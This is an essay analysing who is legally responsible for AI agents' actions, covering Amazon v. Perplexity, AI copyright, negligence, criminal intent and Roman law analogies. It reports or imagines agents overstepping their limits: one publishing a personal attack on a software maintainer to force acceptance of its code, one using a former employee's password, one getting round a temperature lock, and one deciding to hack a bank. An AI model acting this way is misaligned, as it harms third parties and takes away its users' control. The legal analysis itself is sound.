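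That criterion has some merit. A friend who guides someone round a museum by telephone hasn't entered the museum, however detailed the directions, while a friend who borrows the ticket and walks in has. But if Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers, the legal answer might change even though the user's will would not. The shopper would type the same request and get the same toothpaste. Wu points out that agents are moving towards running on providers' servers, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer.

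The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed. This seems to me the weakest part of the ruling, because Perplexity's instructions help cause each new page to load, even if the shopper's request started the process.

### What the court left open

The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before it. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself accesses Amazon's servers. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

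According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the judges also left elements of the CFAA claim undecided, including whether Perplexity lacked authorisation and whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the statute requires. They were reviewing a preliminary order, so they ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to succeed, and the lawsuit went back to the district court.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, FindLaw (2026) reported. The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Their ruling depends on a description of which machine contacts which, so it would be much weaker if that description proved false.

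By then Amazon had also started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions the shoppers had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit had already preserved, in a footnote, Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms for users.

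A ruling that protects the provider can leave the user more exposed. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, asks where users stand if Perplexity is not liable. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of people who break its rules by using agents, though Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that it has closed any over the Assistant. Shops have obvious reasons not to punish their customers, but the owner of a website that earns nothing from its visitors might be more willing to punish them.

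### Three questions for the next case

The commentary on internetcases proposes that courts should look at three things:

- how specifically the user defined the objective, as opposed to leaving the means open
- whether the provider's system was general-purpose or built for the contested result
- whether the event followed from ordinary, foreseeable use or from a path that the provider engineered

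This reasoning gives much the same result in the toothpaste case as the Ninth Circuit reached. The shopper named a product and a shop, Comet can visit any website, and buying toothpaste is an ordinary use of a shopping assistant. However, Amazon alleges that Perplexity changed how the Assistant identified itself after Amazon began blocking it. That could support the opposite result, because a feature built to get past one shop's block looks like a path the provider engineered. The judges noted this dispute but did not resolve it.

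Wu disagrees about that fact because he starts by asking whose task the agent was doing. He would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right to enter, unless the provider used the visit for its own projects, such as gathering data. Under this test the disguise doesn't matter, because it only let shoppers finish the shopping they had asked for.

The disguise can serve the user and still be the provider's own act, just as a getaway driver who hides the number plate serves the passenger but also does something of his own that the passenger may not know about. Wu seems right that the shopping was the user's. But the user who asked for toothpaste never chose to evade a block, and it is odd to treat that choice as hers when people at Perplexity would have made it on purpose.

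Suppose an agent has more freedom. The hotel manager tells it to keep the minibars stocked as cheaply as possible, and it runs for months on the provider's own computers. It finds that a wholesaler shows its lowest prices only to members. It then finds a former employee's password for the wholesaler's site in the hotel's old emails and logs in.

The three questions give no clear answer here because they compare the user's connection to the act with the provider's, and both are weak. Her objective was broad, which weakens her connection to the login, and the provider's is weakened because the system is general-purpose. Using someone else's password is hardly ordinary use, but nobody at the provider designed the system to do that either.

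Under Wu's test, the entry counts as the manager's because the agent was running her errand. It was also unauthorised, because an agent can inherit only its user's rights, and she had no right to that account. The Ninth Circuit's criterion might attribute the entry to the provider instead, since its computers contacted the wholesaler's. But the CFAA punishes only *intentional* access, and neither the manager nor anyone at the provider intended this, so a court could attribute the entry to either of them and still find nobody guilty of hacking.

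The first of the three questions also needs care, because if a vaguer objective always weakened the user's link to the act, people could disown an agent's conduct by telling it less. In the dice experiments, far more people cheated by setting a goal than by writing down a lie, which shows how attractive that would be. An objective's specificity is therefore better evidence of the user's will when the user had no reason to be vague.

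The minibar agent example suggests that greater autonomy can move an act away from the provider as well as the user. If the provider's engineers trained the agent to get past login pages, the act moves back towards the provider. This is because people made that choice, not because the agent was autonomous.

### Who is the author?

The same machines also make things that people want to claim as their own. Suppose the manager types a request for a picture of a cat in a dressing gown, likes the result, and prints it on postcards. She can stop a rival hotel from copying the postcard only if the picture has an author.

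Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The judges noted that the Copyright Act bases the length of protection on the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the system, but the judges didn't decide this because he had raised it too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court's ruling requires a human author but doesn't settle how much that human has to do.

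The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so the Office asks whether a person determined the work's expressive elements. Its example was a long prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

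On this view, repeated prompting does little to strengthen a user's claim to authorship. The US Copyright Office compared it to rolling dice again, since the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Jason Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office still refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts the AI had generated.

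People can copyright what they contribute themselves. An artist who feeds in her own drawing keeps her rights in whatever part of it remains visible in the output. Someone who edits or arranges generated material can own the edits or the arrangement. In early 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture Kent Keirsey made by marking one area after another and having the AI fill each in. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts but not the parts themselves.

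One objection is that some accepted artists also leave a lot to chance. Jackson Pollock didn't decide where every drop of paint would land. The Office replied that he chose the colours, the number of layers and the movements of his own arm. The difference is real, but it is one of degree and could shrink as image systems follow instructions more exactly. The Office said it might reconsider if prompts came to give users enough control.

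It also rejected the idea that a person becomes an author by adopting a result they like. In contract law, the manager can make an unauthorised order her own by ratifying it, but she can't become the author of the cat by adopting it. Chiodo and colleagues' ranking, which places someone who merely accepts an output below someone who works on it back and forth, fits the law better here than it did for refunds.

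### Credit and blame

Suppose the postcard cat is a close copy of a cartoonist's character that the manager has never seen. A court that follows *Cablevision* could treat her click as the act that made the copy, though the cartoonist might argue that the provider made it because its system produced the likeness. If she made the copy, she can be liable for it even though she doesn't own the picture.

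The manager can fairly get the blame but not the credit for the same click, because the two rules depend on different choices. She can infringe just by choosing to have a picture made, but she is its author only if she also chose a good deal of what it looks like. The consequences differ too. If nobody is the author, everyone may use the cat and the manager loses only the power to stop them, whereas the cartoonist bears the loss if nobody is liable for the copying.

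Not every benefit requires this much control. When an agent finds a cheap flight, the traveller gets the seat even though she chose neither the airline nor the hour, but she can't reasonably take credit for finding the flight. Authorship is more like that credit than like the seat, because it depends on who made the work.

Blame sometimes requires more will than credit. Civil liability for copying requires very little, but a conviction for hacking requires intention, which many authors of AI-assisted pictures could never show for any particular detail. Intending a work also does not always make someone its author. Someone who orders an AI agent to copy a film intends every frame of the copy but is the author of none. American courts have also held songwriters liable for unconsciously reproducing old tunes, though these songwriters may have chosen every note without intending to copy.

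## Who answers for harm that the user did not want?

Suppose the hotel manager connects her agent to the heating and hot water and tells it to cut the energy bill. The agent keeps the hot-water tank at 40°C instead of the usual 60°C for six weeks. *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause severe pneumonia, multiply in lukewarm water, and a guest who showers in it spends ten days in hospital. The manager would never have agreed to risk anyone's health for a smaller bill.

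### A careless permission

The manager may still be liable for negligence. The guest has to show that the manager owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The guest doesn't have to show that the manager wanted the illness or even knew the temperature.

The manager may have been careless in letting an untested agent control the tank, in wording the permission without a minimum temperature, or in letting six weeks pass without anyone checking the readings. These are all things the manager did or failed to do, so the guest can win without proving that lowering the temperature was the manager's act.

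Courts judge carelessness partly by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this, under which a person is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If a €200 alarm on the tank would have removed a 1% chance of a €400,000 injury, *B* is €200 and *P* × *L* is €4,000, so the manager should have bought the alarm.

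Liability for negligence is therefore a poor guide to will. Ben, who tested his agent on last year's complaints and capped its spending, willed its refunds more fully than someone who gives an agent a one-line instruction and leaves. But he is less likely to be negligent, because he took more care.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

Now suppose the tank has a locked minimum temperature, and the agent gets round the lock by recording the boiler as under repair, which shuts it off for twenty hours a day. Nobody at the hotel could have predicted this, but that probably doesn't help the manager, because courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about.

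The classic case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside, it fell down the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The explosion was unforeseeable, but it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and caught fire, damaging a wharf. The ship's operators were not liable for the fire because the court accepted that they could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water, even though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf.

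An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, so its user often can't foresee them, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out. But the user can foresee the steps a task normally involves. An agent told to send an email will write some text and send it, and an agent told to save energy will look for places to use less heat.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement from July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers developers or deployers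 "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. A hotel can guard against "illness from badly kept hot water", but "an AI agent doing something harmful" is foreseeable whenever anyone switches one on, so almost any accident would pass the foreseeability test under that description. Yao accepts that the broad description may show that somebody owed a duty of care, but objects that it can't be used to divide the loss between a user and a developer. The narrower description also seems fairer, since it identifies a danger the manager could have done something about.

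*Operational Agency* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that everyone will escape responsibility. The user can say the instructions were lawful and general, the developer can say the tool was general-purpose, and the agent's autonomy makes it hard to say what care either should have taken. This is not much of a problem in the hot water case, because hotels already have to know about *Legionella*. It is a bigger problem in the minibar case, where the agent logged in to a wholesaler's site with a former employee's password. Tort law can usually allocate responsibility if the user has firm control or the developer can clearly foresee the harm, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) observes, but neither is true in the minibar case.

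### Employees and their own business

An employer can be liable even if it was not careless. If a hotel engineer negligently turns the tank down to 40°C, the hotel must compensate the guest even if it chose, trained and supervised him well. This is vicarious liability, which American lawyers also call *respondeat superior*, and it applies to wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

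An employer's liability ends when employees go off on their own business. A driver collecting the hotel's linen who stops two streets away for a sandwich has made a *detour*, and the hotel is still liable if he hits a cyclist. If he drives eighty kilometres to a friend's wedding, he is on a *frolic*, a term from an English case of 1834, and the hotel is not liable.

An employee who disobeys an order is not necessarily on a frolic, meaning outside the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver obstructed a rival's bus, which his employer had expressly forbidden, and overturned it. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, though in a prohibited way. An employer can thus be liable for an act that falls outside even permission, the sixth and lowest degree of will.

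The rule for independent contractors is more lenient. Someone who hires a plumbing firm to achieve a result, and leaves the methods to the firm, is generally not liable for its negligence.

### When the actor cannot be sued

The law can't simply treat an AI agent as an employee or a contractor, though it resembles both. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable. But the hotel can be vicariously liable for the manager if she uses the agent carelessly. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, are "non-delegable", so a hospital would probably be liable if an AI harmed a patient, even if the hospital had not been negligent in using the AI.

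This leaves a gap when the manager has been careful and no such duty applies. The hotel is liable if its engineer carelessly turned the tank down, but if the agent did it, there may be no careless person for whom the hotel could answer. Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a hotel is bound more readily by its agent's orders than by an unauthorised clerk's. In tort, it is liable less readily for its agent than for an employee, so a wholesaler may be better protected against the hotel's agent than a guest is.

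One remedy would be to extend the rule that makes employers liable so that it also covers deployers of AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deployer who can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has the control that makes an employer liable. A court would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by a machine, perhaps by asking whether a human engineer who did the same thing would have been negligent.

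Another remedy is strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Solicitors Journal reports that a Singapore government agency considered this in a May 2026 discussion paper without reaching firm conclusions. Some commentators compare agents to animals. In common law countries, the keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal can be liable regardless. On this analogy, a predictable assistant is like a dog and an agent with broad powers is like a tiger. But a deployer can make an agent far less dangerous by taking away a password, while a keeper can do little about a tiger's strength. Strict liability would also treat careful and careless deployers alike, although both would still save money by preventing accidents.

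### Yao's framework

Yao tries to preserve liability based on fault by sorting cases according to who planned the harmful step. There are three main categories, one of which covers two arrangements.

| Relationship | Example | Matching legal doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person controls each step | Using a calculator | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
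| Joint planning: the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning: the agent advises and the person acts | Lawyers filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who failed to check, or the developer if the system concealed its uncertainty |
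| Autonomous drift: the agent replaces the person's goal | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour, with strict product liability | The developer |

Yao would have courts classify a harmful step by reading the agent's log. They would check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of ordinary means and ends linked that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. If the agent used unauthorised means to reach the person's goal, the case still counts as joint planning. It becomes drift only if the agent replaced that goal with one of its own.

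The Davos sponsorship counts as joint planning under this test because it was a way to get the access Heyneman wanted. He chose the goal but not the means, like someone who hires a contractor. So Yao would hold responsible those who let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

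Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. Under it, agents should ask before taking high-risk steps, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs are missing, courts could draw conclusions against whoever controlled them. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

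### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required a human in the loop for new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a personal attack on him of about 1,100 words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

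The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had set it up to find software projects, submit code and monitor mentions of itself on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yao adds that it had permission to blog. The operator gave little day-to-day guidance, sending messages such as "Respond how you want". He says he neither asked for the attack nor read it before publication, and Shambaugh believes him.

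The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech. It also had rules against being an asshole and leaking private information, with everything else "fair game". The file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so the operator may not have written all of the wording.

The operator had therefore given the agent standing permission to blog about almost any subject. Whether that permission covered this post depends on whether the post broke the rule against being an asshole, and most people would probably think it did. He wanted the agent to write in public and argue back, but there is no evidence that he wanted it to attack Shambaugh.

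To claim libel, Shambaugh would need to identify false statements of fact, not just insulting opinions. The law professor Eugene Volokh told Lawfare that negligence might then be enough under American law if the target is a private person with provable losses. A court could find it negligent to give an agent a combative personality and let it post freely to a blog without review.

English law might give operators a reason not to review what their agents publish. The UK taskforce suggests that people count as publishers if they participated in or authorised the publication, which is more likely if they reviewed the text beforehand or deployed the AI to publish statements in the course of business. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce means that anyone who manually reviews the output is liable as an editor. Someone who runs a blogging agent as a hobby and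 never reads its posts would avoid both of the taskforce's factors. It would be better to treat setting up a blog for an agent as authorising its ordinary posts, and to treat the lack of review as a reason for liability.

No court has divided responsibility in this case. Yao would make the operator's share depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and which warnings he ignored, and would consider placing primary liability on a developer or deployer who enabled unreviewed publication. The operator here was also the deployer, since he ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine he controlled. He also rotated between AI companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. He should therefore bear the largest share. OpenClaw's developers might bear a smaller share for letting an agent publish claims about a named person without confirmation, and the model companies would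 probably bear little or none.

The operator's share of the responsibility grows after the attack is published. He says that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to "act more professional". He left it running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator had become too interested in his "social experiment" to stop it. If so, he tolerated the agent's conduct for a purpose of his own, and he would be almost entirely responsible for any further harm it did in those six days.

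### The trouble with the contractor comparison

This case is hard to classify under Yao's framework. Yao treats writing the attack as moving towards drift, because the operator's instructions didn't call for it. But if the agent was trying to get its code accepted, the attack was an unauthorised means to the operator's goal, which is joint planning under Yao's own sorting rule. The classification matters because drift ends the user's vicarious liability altogether.

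The main objection to the framework is that the control test rewards people for saying little. A user who specifies only the goal resembles someone who hires a contractor, and so usually escapes liability, while a user who dictates the method resembles an employer. The dice experiments suggest that some people would take advantage of this.

The lenient rule for contractors also makes more sense when the contractor is a separate business that the victim can sue. Yao would make the developer or deployer pay instead. That works well when the provider left out a spending cap that every user needed. It is less fair when the user ignored an available cap, although Yao would then assign the user some of the fault.

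Courts can avoid much of the problem by considering the user's own negligence separately. A frolic ends an employer's liability for the employee's wrong, but not for carelessly hiring a dangerous driver. Similarly, the manager who never set a minimum temperature would remain liable for that omission, however the agent's conduct was classified.

### Autonomy as an excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

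The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden argument, but described one who had tried it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, that it was possible to buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

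AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss among developers, modifiers and users, and it doesn't make any of them liable without the usual proof. Judges will also have to distinguish between two similar arguments. The manager may not argue that she escapes liability because the agent shut off the boiler by itself, but she may argue, with largely the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen such a shutdown. Technology and business groups had feared that the bill would exclude this evidence, but late amendments clarified that defendants could still use it.

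### Defective products

Product liability lets the victim seek compensation without proving who was careless. *Operational Agency* notes that American courts have often declined to treat software as a product. This is an obstacle to Yao's proposal of strict liability for drift. According to Enyo Law, strict product liability in England would cover AI only when it is built into a physical product, such as a robot.

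The European Union has chosen a broader rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A manufacturer is liable if a defective product causes damage, even if the victim can't prove fault. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release.

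If the hotel were in the EU, the guest with pneumonia could therefore sue the agent's provider. She might argue that an agent designed to manage buildings should refuse to keep hot water at a dangerous temperature. The directive covers personal injury, but not purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not help someone in Heyneman's or Shambaugh's position. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that might cover some of the software hobbyists use to run agents.

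The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules must rely mainly on each country's ordinary law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also be at fault before any customer gives an instruction. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, including one in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

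The court has not yet decided these allegations. They rest on the familiar theory that the company is at fault for how it built and supervised its systems, much as the guest blames the manager for how the manager set up the hot water. California would not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a cyberattack. It is less clear whether AB 316 applies, because it refers to harm to "the plaintiff", and here the plaintiff is the state.

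### Guilty acts and guilty minds

Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. It requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty, and normally a guilty state of mind. Fenyk (2026) explains in *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability* that Czech law understands conduct as an outward expression of will, so what a person does while unconscious or under hypnosis doesn't count as conduct. According to Fenyk, an AI agent has no will in this sense, so it can't commit a crime itself.

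The user acted voluntarily by typing an instruction or switching the agent on. But that act is usually innocent, so guilt depends on what the user was thinking. The Model Penal Code, an influential American text of 1962, distinguishes four states of mind. The hot-water case can illustrate each.

| State of mind | What it means | The manager and the hot water |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | She has the agent cool the tank to make a guest ill |
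| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | She wants only to save money, but is sure that someone will fall ill |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She reads a warning about bacteria and ignores it |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it was a gross departure from reasonable care | She never thinks about bacteria at all |

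Even the lowest of these requires more than civil negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes an English test that requires "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime. The paper adds that users may find it harder to claim ignorance as the dangers of agents become better known.

### Acting through an innocent agent

A person can commit a crime by getting someone else to carry it out unknowingly. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way.

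Someone who orders an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account is in a similar position. A court can treat the agent as an instrument, like a gun or a forged key, so it may not need the doctrine of innocent agency, which concerns people. *R v Michael* suggests that the person would still be guilty if the agent broke in by an unexpected method.

The doctrine can't establish a guilty mind where nobody had one. Henry Brown, the character in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, asked an AI to make money quickly, and it decided to hack a bank. If he honestly expected it to trade shares, he didn't intend theft, even if the money was useful to him.

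### Standing permission and toleration in criminal law

A standing permission can involve any of the four states of mind or, like the manager's refund rule, none. But suppose she tells her agent to keep the hotel's review score above 4.8 and adds that she doesn't want to know how. If she is practically certain that it will post fake reviews, she has knowledge of the fraud, even though she didn't choose any particular review. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In 2011 the US Supreme Court described this as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. A carefully vague instruction might meet that standard, though an innocent one that is merely short doesn't.

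With toleration, the state of mind is often easier to prove than the act. Suppose the manager learns in the fourth week that the agent has cooled the tank, and does nothing despite understanding the danger. Criminal law doesn't generally punish people for failing to prevent harm, but there are exceptions for those who created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had done nothing about a fire he had started.

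By the same reasoning, the manager could be reckless from the fourth week onwards, and guilty of an offence if a guest then died. Toleration expresses less will than standing permission, but here it would be much more serious than her original instruction. If she had never learned of the temperature, she would not have knowingly allowed the cooling, and a prosecutor could usually allege gross negligence at most.

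### Should people be punished without intent?

Fenyk proposes criminal liability for people who create, control and monitor AI systems, but insists on individual fault. A legislature could go further and punish anyone whose agent causes serious harm, whatever they intended or knew. Victims might welcome this, and prosecutors would no longer have to establish what a user was thinking when they wrote an instruction months earlier.

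One argument against holding the manager criminally liable is that a conviction would mark her as a criminal, which is hard to justify if she took every reasonable precaution and the agent still found a way to cool the tank. Tort law can compensate the guest without deciding that she did anything wicked. Fenyk summarises Kant's view that there can be no guilt without freedom of choice. The threat of prison also can't make the manager avoid a harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen, though it might persuade her not to use an agent at all.

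This argument is weaker against punishing gross negligence. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people can deserve punishment for thoughtlessness if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. A hotelier who let an agent run the hot water for months without asking about bacteria had both. Hart's argument supports punishing her if a guest dies, but not punishing Ben for a failure that none of his tests revealed.

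The Italian criminologist Enrico Ferri, whom Fenyk also discusses, rejected free will and wanted criminal law to respond to how dangerous an offender was. That approach could justify locking up a person who has done little wrong. It is much less troubling for an AI agent, since a court or regulator could order the hotel to disconnect the agent from the boiler without finding anyone guilty of a crime.

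## Could the law attribute outcomes by degree of will?

Under contract law, the hotel usually either owes the wholesaler the full €20,000 for the 4,000 towels or can refuse the order. Tort liability depends on whether the manager was careless, and criminal liability depends on her state of mind. None of these makes her responsible for a larger or smaller share of the outcome according to how far the agent's act was hers. A law could do that, and Roman law came close.

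### What a Roman master owed

Slaves in Rome ran shops, commanded ships and borrowed money, but a lender could not sue a slave who failed to repay a loan. The lender had to sue the master, and the amount he could recover depended on what the master had done. The comparison with AI agents concerns only this way of assigning liability. Slaves were people with wills of their own, and these rules served owners and creditors rather than the slaves themselves.

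In *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century textbook, the jurist Gaius described the actions (types of lawsuit) open to someone who had done business with a slave.

| What the master had done | Action | What he owed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the dealing | *quod iussu* | The whole debt |
| Appointed the slave to command a ship or manage a business | *exercitoria* for ships, *institoria* for businesses | The whole debt, if it arose from that ship or business |
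| Knew that the slave was trading with a fund | *tributoria* | A fair division of the trading stock and profits among the creditors, himself included |
| Left the slave a fund | *de peculio* | No more than the fund held, after subtracting what the slave owed him |
| Nothing, but gained from the dealing | *de in rem verso* | The amount of his gain |

Roman law treated a master's standing permission for a slave to make deals like an order to make a particular one. Justinian's *The Digest or Pandects*, a sixth-century collection of older legal writings translated into English by S. P. Scott in 1932, gives the example of a master who announces, "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk." He owed as much as a master who had ordered a single purchase, though he could withdraw the permission before the slave ran up a debt. A master who ratified a deal afterwards also owed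 the whole debt. The important distinction was whether the master had authorised the slave to make deals or had merely left him property to trade with.

The *peculium* was money or other property that a master set aside for a slave and could take back at any time. The master needed only a general idea of what was in it. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, uses 5,000 to pay his master's debt and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the 5,000 that paid his debt, but owes the rest only as far as the *peculium* can cover it. If it holds 2,000 after deductions, the lender recovers 7,000. If the master had ordered the loan, the lender would have recovered all 10,000.

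A master who didn't know that his slave was trading with the fund could deduct what the slave owed him before anyone else was paid. A master who knew and didn't object lost that privilege, even if he had never wanted the trade. Suppose the stock is worth 30 gold coins, and the master and two outsiders have each lent the slave 15. A master who didn't know about the trade takes his full 15 and leaves 15 for the outsiders to share. A master who knew gets 10, as does each outsider. If he had ordered the outsiders' loans, he would have owed them their full 30.

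Under these rules, the amount the hotel owed for the towels would depend on what the manager had allowed and whether the hotel had used any of them. If the manager had ordered the purchase, or had put the agent in charge of buying linen, the hotel would owe €20,000. If she had only given it an account holding €3,000 to use as it saw fit, the hotel would owe €3,000. If she had allowed nothing, but the cleaners had used 400 of the towels before she found out, the hotel would owe about €2,000.

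The wholesaler would bear the rest of the loss, which is fair only if he could have known what he was risking. A Roman owner who wanted to stop people dealing with his shop manager had to put up a legible notice in front of the shop. If the manager took the notice down to deceive a customer, the owner still owed the debt. An AI agent could give similar notice by showing the wholesaler a signed limit, much as a shopping agent shows a shop its mandate under the Agent Payments Protocol.

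Victims of theft have no chance to read a notice, and Gaius gave a separate rule for wrongs. The master could pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim, because Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's wrong to cost the master more than the slave was worth. This rule was cruel, and it would also be useless for software. If a hotel handed over its agent's €30 subscription, that would not help the guest who caught pneumonia from the hot water.

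*Operational Agency* cites the Roman rules as an early example of matching liability to the extent of authorisation. This describes most of them fairly, but the action for enrichment did not depend on what the master had authorised, so Roman law did not rely on will alone.

### When a driver stops answering for the driving

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person's responsibility for how a vehicle drives depends on when it is driving itself, rather than on their degree of will. A person becomes the "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is switched on and they are in the vehicle, able to take control but not controlling it. From then on, they generally commit no offence through the way the vehicle drives.

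Suppose the hotel manager switches on such a feature on her way to work. If the car runs a red light, she has committed no offence. If the car then issues a "transition demand", asking her to take over, she keeps her immunity for a set period. After that she is responsible for the driving again, even if she is still reading her newspaper, unless the car has failed to meet a particular requirement of its authorisation. She also has no immunity if she has tampered with the equipment to make the feature work where it shouldn't.

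Some duties stay with her throughout. She must pay road tolls, and she is responsible if she parks the car badly and walks away. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence. Most importantly, she is responsible for the decision to switch on the feature. She commits an offence if she does so when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, she could go to prison for life.

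The Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver for most legal purposes, but this doesn't make her the cause of anything the car did that she didn't in fact bring about. It shows that a law can leave duties with the user without treating her as having run a red light when the car did. By contrast, under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, the towel order is the hotel's act whether or not anyone there wanted it.

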